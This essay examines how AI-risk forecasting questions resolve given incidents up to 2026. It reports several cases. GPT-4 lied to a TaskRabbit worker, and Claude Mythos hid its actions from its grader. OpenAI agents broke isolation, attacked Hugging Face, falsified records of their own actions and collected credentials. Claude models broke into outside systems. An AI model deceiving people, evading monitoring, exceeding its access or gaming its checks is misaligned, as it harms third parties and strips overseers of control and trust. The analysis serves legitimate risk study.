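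A strict reader could choose an even earlier date. In March 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described a test in which the model told a worker on the site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. When the superforecasters answered ZD30 that July, they could have answered close to 100% if they had applied the criteria literally and remembered this episode. They averaged 32%, and the concerned experts averaged 66%. Many of these forecasters were probably picturing something more serious than the criteria require.

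With a yes resolution, the experts' average forecast gets a logarithmic score of −0.42 and the superforecasters' gets −1.14, where zero is perfect. The experts did better, but perhaps only because they knew more about what labs put in their safety reports.

The problem is worse for the conditional forecasts. The superforecasters' average relative risk for ZD30 was 3.2, so if the criterion is read literally, a chatbot inventing references should have led them to roughly triple their estimates of extinction risk. It is hard to believe that any of them would have done so. They were more likely thinking of something like the original prompt, which was about deliberate deception by a deployed system.

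Later reports came closer to that. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview worked out how to hide its actions from the software grading it and left this reasoning out of its working notes. Anthropic said nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, but reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent" from the final version.

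Yet in its risk report, Anthropic wrote that the same model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released. Both statements can be true, because a more capable model is better at getting around restrictions, so even rare lapses can do more harm. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* argues that this is exactly the kind of failure researchers have feared for decades, even though the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks rather than pursue a hidden goal. ZD30 could therefore resolve yes while alignment improves and the danger still grows.

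The closest match to the prompt is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills by running them as agents, separate copies that each work through a task alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also studied how to falsify records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they had got their answers. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

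Nobody could call that a slip. The main difference from the prompt is that it happened in a test rather than after deployment.

It is less clear whether the attack would satisfy ZD30's other two routes. One requires a company, a government or an independent regulator to report that the system deceived, or may have deceived, its developers. METR is none of these, though OpenAI invited it to investigate. The other requires at least $10,000 of damage and a panel of experts who conclude that the system was hiding its plans. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated, and a lenient reader might count the three as a panel.

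Anthropic's incidents show how much the answer depends on the word "may". In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It concluded that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, but also found that Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. ZD30 counts passive deception, so a determined reader could use even a report that found no cover-up to justify a yes.

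### A model that OpenAI switched off

Autonomous hacking is one of the seven kinds of power-seeking behaviour that count towards ZA50, as long as the developer then tries to disable the system. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the internal research model that drove the attack. According to its technical report, the company had stopped all training and use of the model three days earlier.

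The model probably meets the requirement that the system cost at least $5 million. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model also involved in the attack. The question writers noted that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, had cost an estimated $35 million to train in 2017.

ZA50's criteria require only an attempt to disable the model, with no minimum duration. They have therefore been met, 24 years before the deadline, even though OpenAI has kept the option of bringing the model back, subject to reviews and safeguards. The experts had given ZA50 a 54% chance and the superforecasters 38%.

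The case also matches the prompt well, because the attack caused the shutdown. It is doubtful whether the agents were seeking power. OpenAI's first account described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and METR thought their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. Neither account describes a model seeking power for its own sake.

But OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting credentials that might help the group. This resembles the convergent instrumental subgoals that people worried about power-seeking AI usually have in mind.

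OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", the same term McCaslin and colleagues used for ZA50 in its title. One of the independent investigators warned on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack might be the last warning shot we get.

ZA50 does not distinguish between a prompt shutdown and a late one. The shutdown shows, reassuringly, that OpenAI could still turn its model off, but the company was slow to see that it should. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages. After a security alert on June 27, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face and then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters before the company began stopping the test runs on July 19.

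Anthropic's models also hacked outside organisations, but those incidents probably don't meet the criteria. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23. Stopping a test doesn't disable the model being tested, and the report doesn't mention disabling any models. The answer to ZA50 therefore depends on the developer's reaction as well as the model's behaviour.

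The versions on forecasting sites differ slightly. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* requires "credible sources" to report the attempt, which is sensible but may not provide much independent evidence. For example, The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* reported that the model had been mothballed, but gave OpenAI as its source.

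Manifold's market was at 66% in May 2025. Metaculus' question *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* was at 70% in October 2024, with only 12 forecasters. Both figures predate the attack, so they don't show whether forecasters think it settles the question.

A related market shows how much the resolution can matter. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* put the chance of extinction from AI at 45% if a developer shuts down a power-seeking system by 2050, and at 13% if none does. Combined with Manifold's 66% chance of a shutdown, those prices imply an overall risk of about 34%. The relative risk is therefore 1.3 (45% divided by 34%), close to the experts' 1.4. Hardly anyone had traded in this market, so the 45% deserves little weight, but anyone who trusted it should have raised their estimate of extinction by 11 percentage points in July.

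### Capability tests that became too easy, or impossible

Two of CX70's four requirements concern capability, and the question writers meant them to identify AGI. One is a knowledge test in 57 subjects. OpenAI reported that o1-preview averaged 90.8% on it in 2024, so a model passed the overall threshold of 90% within about two years of the interviews.

The threshold of 75% in every subject may be impossible to reach honestly. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of a hand-checked sample of the test's virology questions. Some were only badly worded, but others had the wrong answer marked as correct. If the answer key is wrong on more than a quarter of the virology questions, someone who answered every question correctly would score below 75%, and a model could pass only by having memorised the mistakes. Read literally, CX70 could then resolve yes in 2070, meaning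 that aligned AGI does not exist, because of errors in the answer key.

The 90% threshold for programming once looked distant too. In 2022, the best-known coding system, AlphaCode, solved under 10% of the problems with five attempts at each. METR (2026) reports that agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks, so the best models would very probably meet the threshold today. Labs have largely moved on to harder tests, though, so somebody would have to run the old one to confirm it.

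If we set aside the faulty answer key, only the two alignment requirements remain, which changes what a yes or a no would mean. AI research now looks much less likely to stall, so a yes would more likely mean that powerful systems exist and experts don't trust them. That is closer to what the author feared, so the superforecasters' relative risk of 0.8, which probably reflected a stall, is out of date.

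A "no" answer has become less informative, because a modest chatbot that does well in exams, writes decent code and has the trust of safety researchers would count as aligned AGI, even if nobody could control the far more powerful systems being built at the same time.

The alignment requirements have held up better, especially the one that depends on researchers' confidence. Good results on alignment tests are not enough. Anthropic's checks before releasing Claude Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the model later showed. When Anthropic recreated part of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models misbehaved in these tests about 30% of the time. CX70 requires 75% confidence, and few safety researchers who had read those figures would have that much confidence in any of the three models.

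### A trillion dollars, and a team that no longer exists

Whether VL70's three-year window has opened depends on what counts towards its $1 trillion of spending on compute.

The same expert's other question about this threshold, VL50, suggests a narrow definition, because it uses the estimated cost of training up to 50 of the most notable models. Even at $2 billion each, 50 models would cost only $100 billion. A broad definition would include all the chips, buildings and electricity that companies buy for AI. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, took in about $370 billion from data centres in its four financial years to January 2026, and its sales have kept growing. With other companies' chips and the cost of the data centres themselves, the total has probably passed $1 trillion or soon will.

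The criteria don't specify which definition applies or who should announce that the window has opened. The panel has to vote within those three years on whether alignment is hard. That vote may be due before 2030 under the broad definition, but it could be decades away under the narrow one.

The original prompt was about revenue, and investors pay for data centres years before the revenue arrives, which it may never do. A panel that met now would judge an earlier stage of the technology than the one the expert described. The criteria do guard against one kind of change, because they have the people who led Open Philanthropy in 2022 nominate the panel. Those people are still easy to identify, although the organisation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

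STQ205 has changed in a different way. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

OpenAI could still declare success before the deadline, but this is very unlikely after it had to explain over the summer how its agents had hacked another company. In 2023, a "no" would have been fairly good evidence that alignment is hard, because it would have meant that a well-funded team had tried for four years and failed. Now it would mostly mean that OpenAI ended the attempt after less than a year. The superforecasters had rated this question the most informative of the ten they judged from forecasting sites, though it scored only 0.28% of the maximum.

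### Tighter rules, or judges who apply the intent

One response is to write stricter criteria, and ZD30 is the strongest argument for doing so. Its writers could have required a deployed system and excluded behaviour that a lab had provoked in a test. They could also have spent an afternoon checking whether anything in the previous year would already have met their criteria. In 2023, that check would have found the case of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker.

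CX70 is evidence for the opposite view. Its most exact requirement, a minimum score in each of 57 subjects, is the one that went wrong. A sensible judge would not penalize a model for answers that differ from a faulty answer key.

So does NG26, the first of the 75 questions to fall due, at the end of 2026. Its prompt was that AI systems are helping to develop AI systems, or starting to use AI tools to extend their own abilities. Hardly anyone in the field would now deny the first of these. But the criteria require two of three other things:

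- Reputable journals have published at least three review articles generated solely by AI.
- At least three apps written solely by AI are in commercial use.
- More than 70% of the authors of highly cited mechanical engineering papers from 2025 say in a survey that they couldn't do their current research without AI.

NG26 could easily resolve no even though its prompt has come true. The apps almost certainly exist, but most journals don't accept AI as an author, so an article written entirely by AI would probably have to hide the fact. The survey also depends on somebody asking the engineers.

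HS30a, the prompt that best describes 2026, never received criteria, so it can't resolve. It was about mild power-seeking becoming common, including interference with the signals that reward a system. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and a judge could at least consider whether this is now "common".

Still, judging by intent can be unfair to the forecasters. The experts gave a 66% probability to ZD30 as worded, including the easy way to meet it. If a judge later counted only a serious deception by a deployed system, the experts would be scored on a question they hadn't answered.

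Judges can also decide too early. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. By September, after more thorough tests, the company had concluded that the models were misaligned because they had misread strong evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless. It also regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. A judge who ruled in August based on Anthropic's account would have got this wrong. Stricter wording would not have prevented the error, but a rule against resolving the question until six months after the incident might have.

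Some question writers compromise by stating the question's purpose in the criteria. One of the popular questions that McCaslin and colleagues collected asks whether a large language model will beat a top chess player. Its writer explains that the question is meant to test whether a general system can play chess without having been built for it, and reserves the right to ignore games played for fun. Another question relies on the RoboCup organisation to announce that robots have met its football goal. The organisation may change its rules, but the goal must still broadly involve autonomous humanoid robots playing against people.

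The trees project, which published its prompts, could do something similar by giving each question two verdicts. It would use the literal verdict to score P(c), since people forecast the literal question. A panel would separately decide whether the event was close enough to the prompt for anyone to act on P(U|c). ZA50 would probably get a yes on both in 2026. ZD30 would have got a literal yes in 2024 but a no from the panel, so nobody would have had to triple their estimate of the probability of extinction because of invented references.
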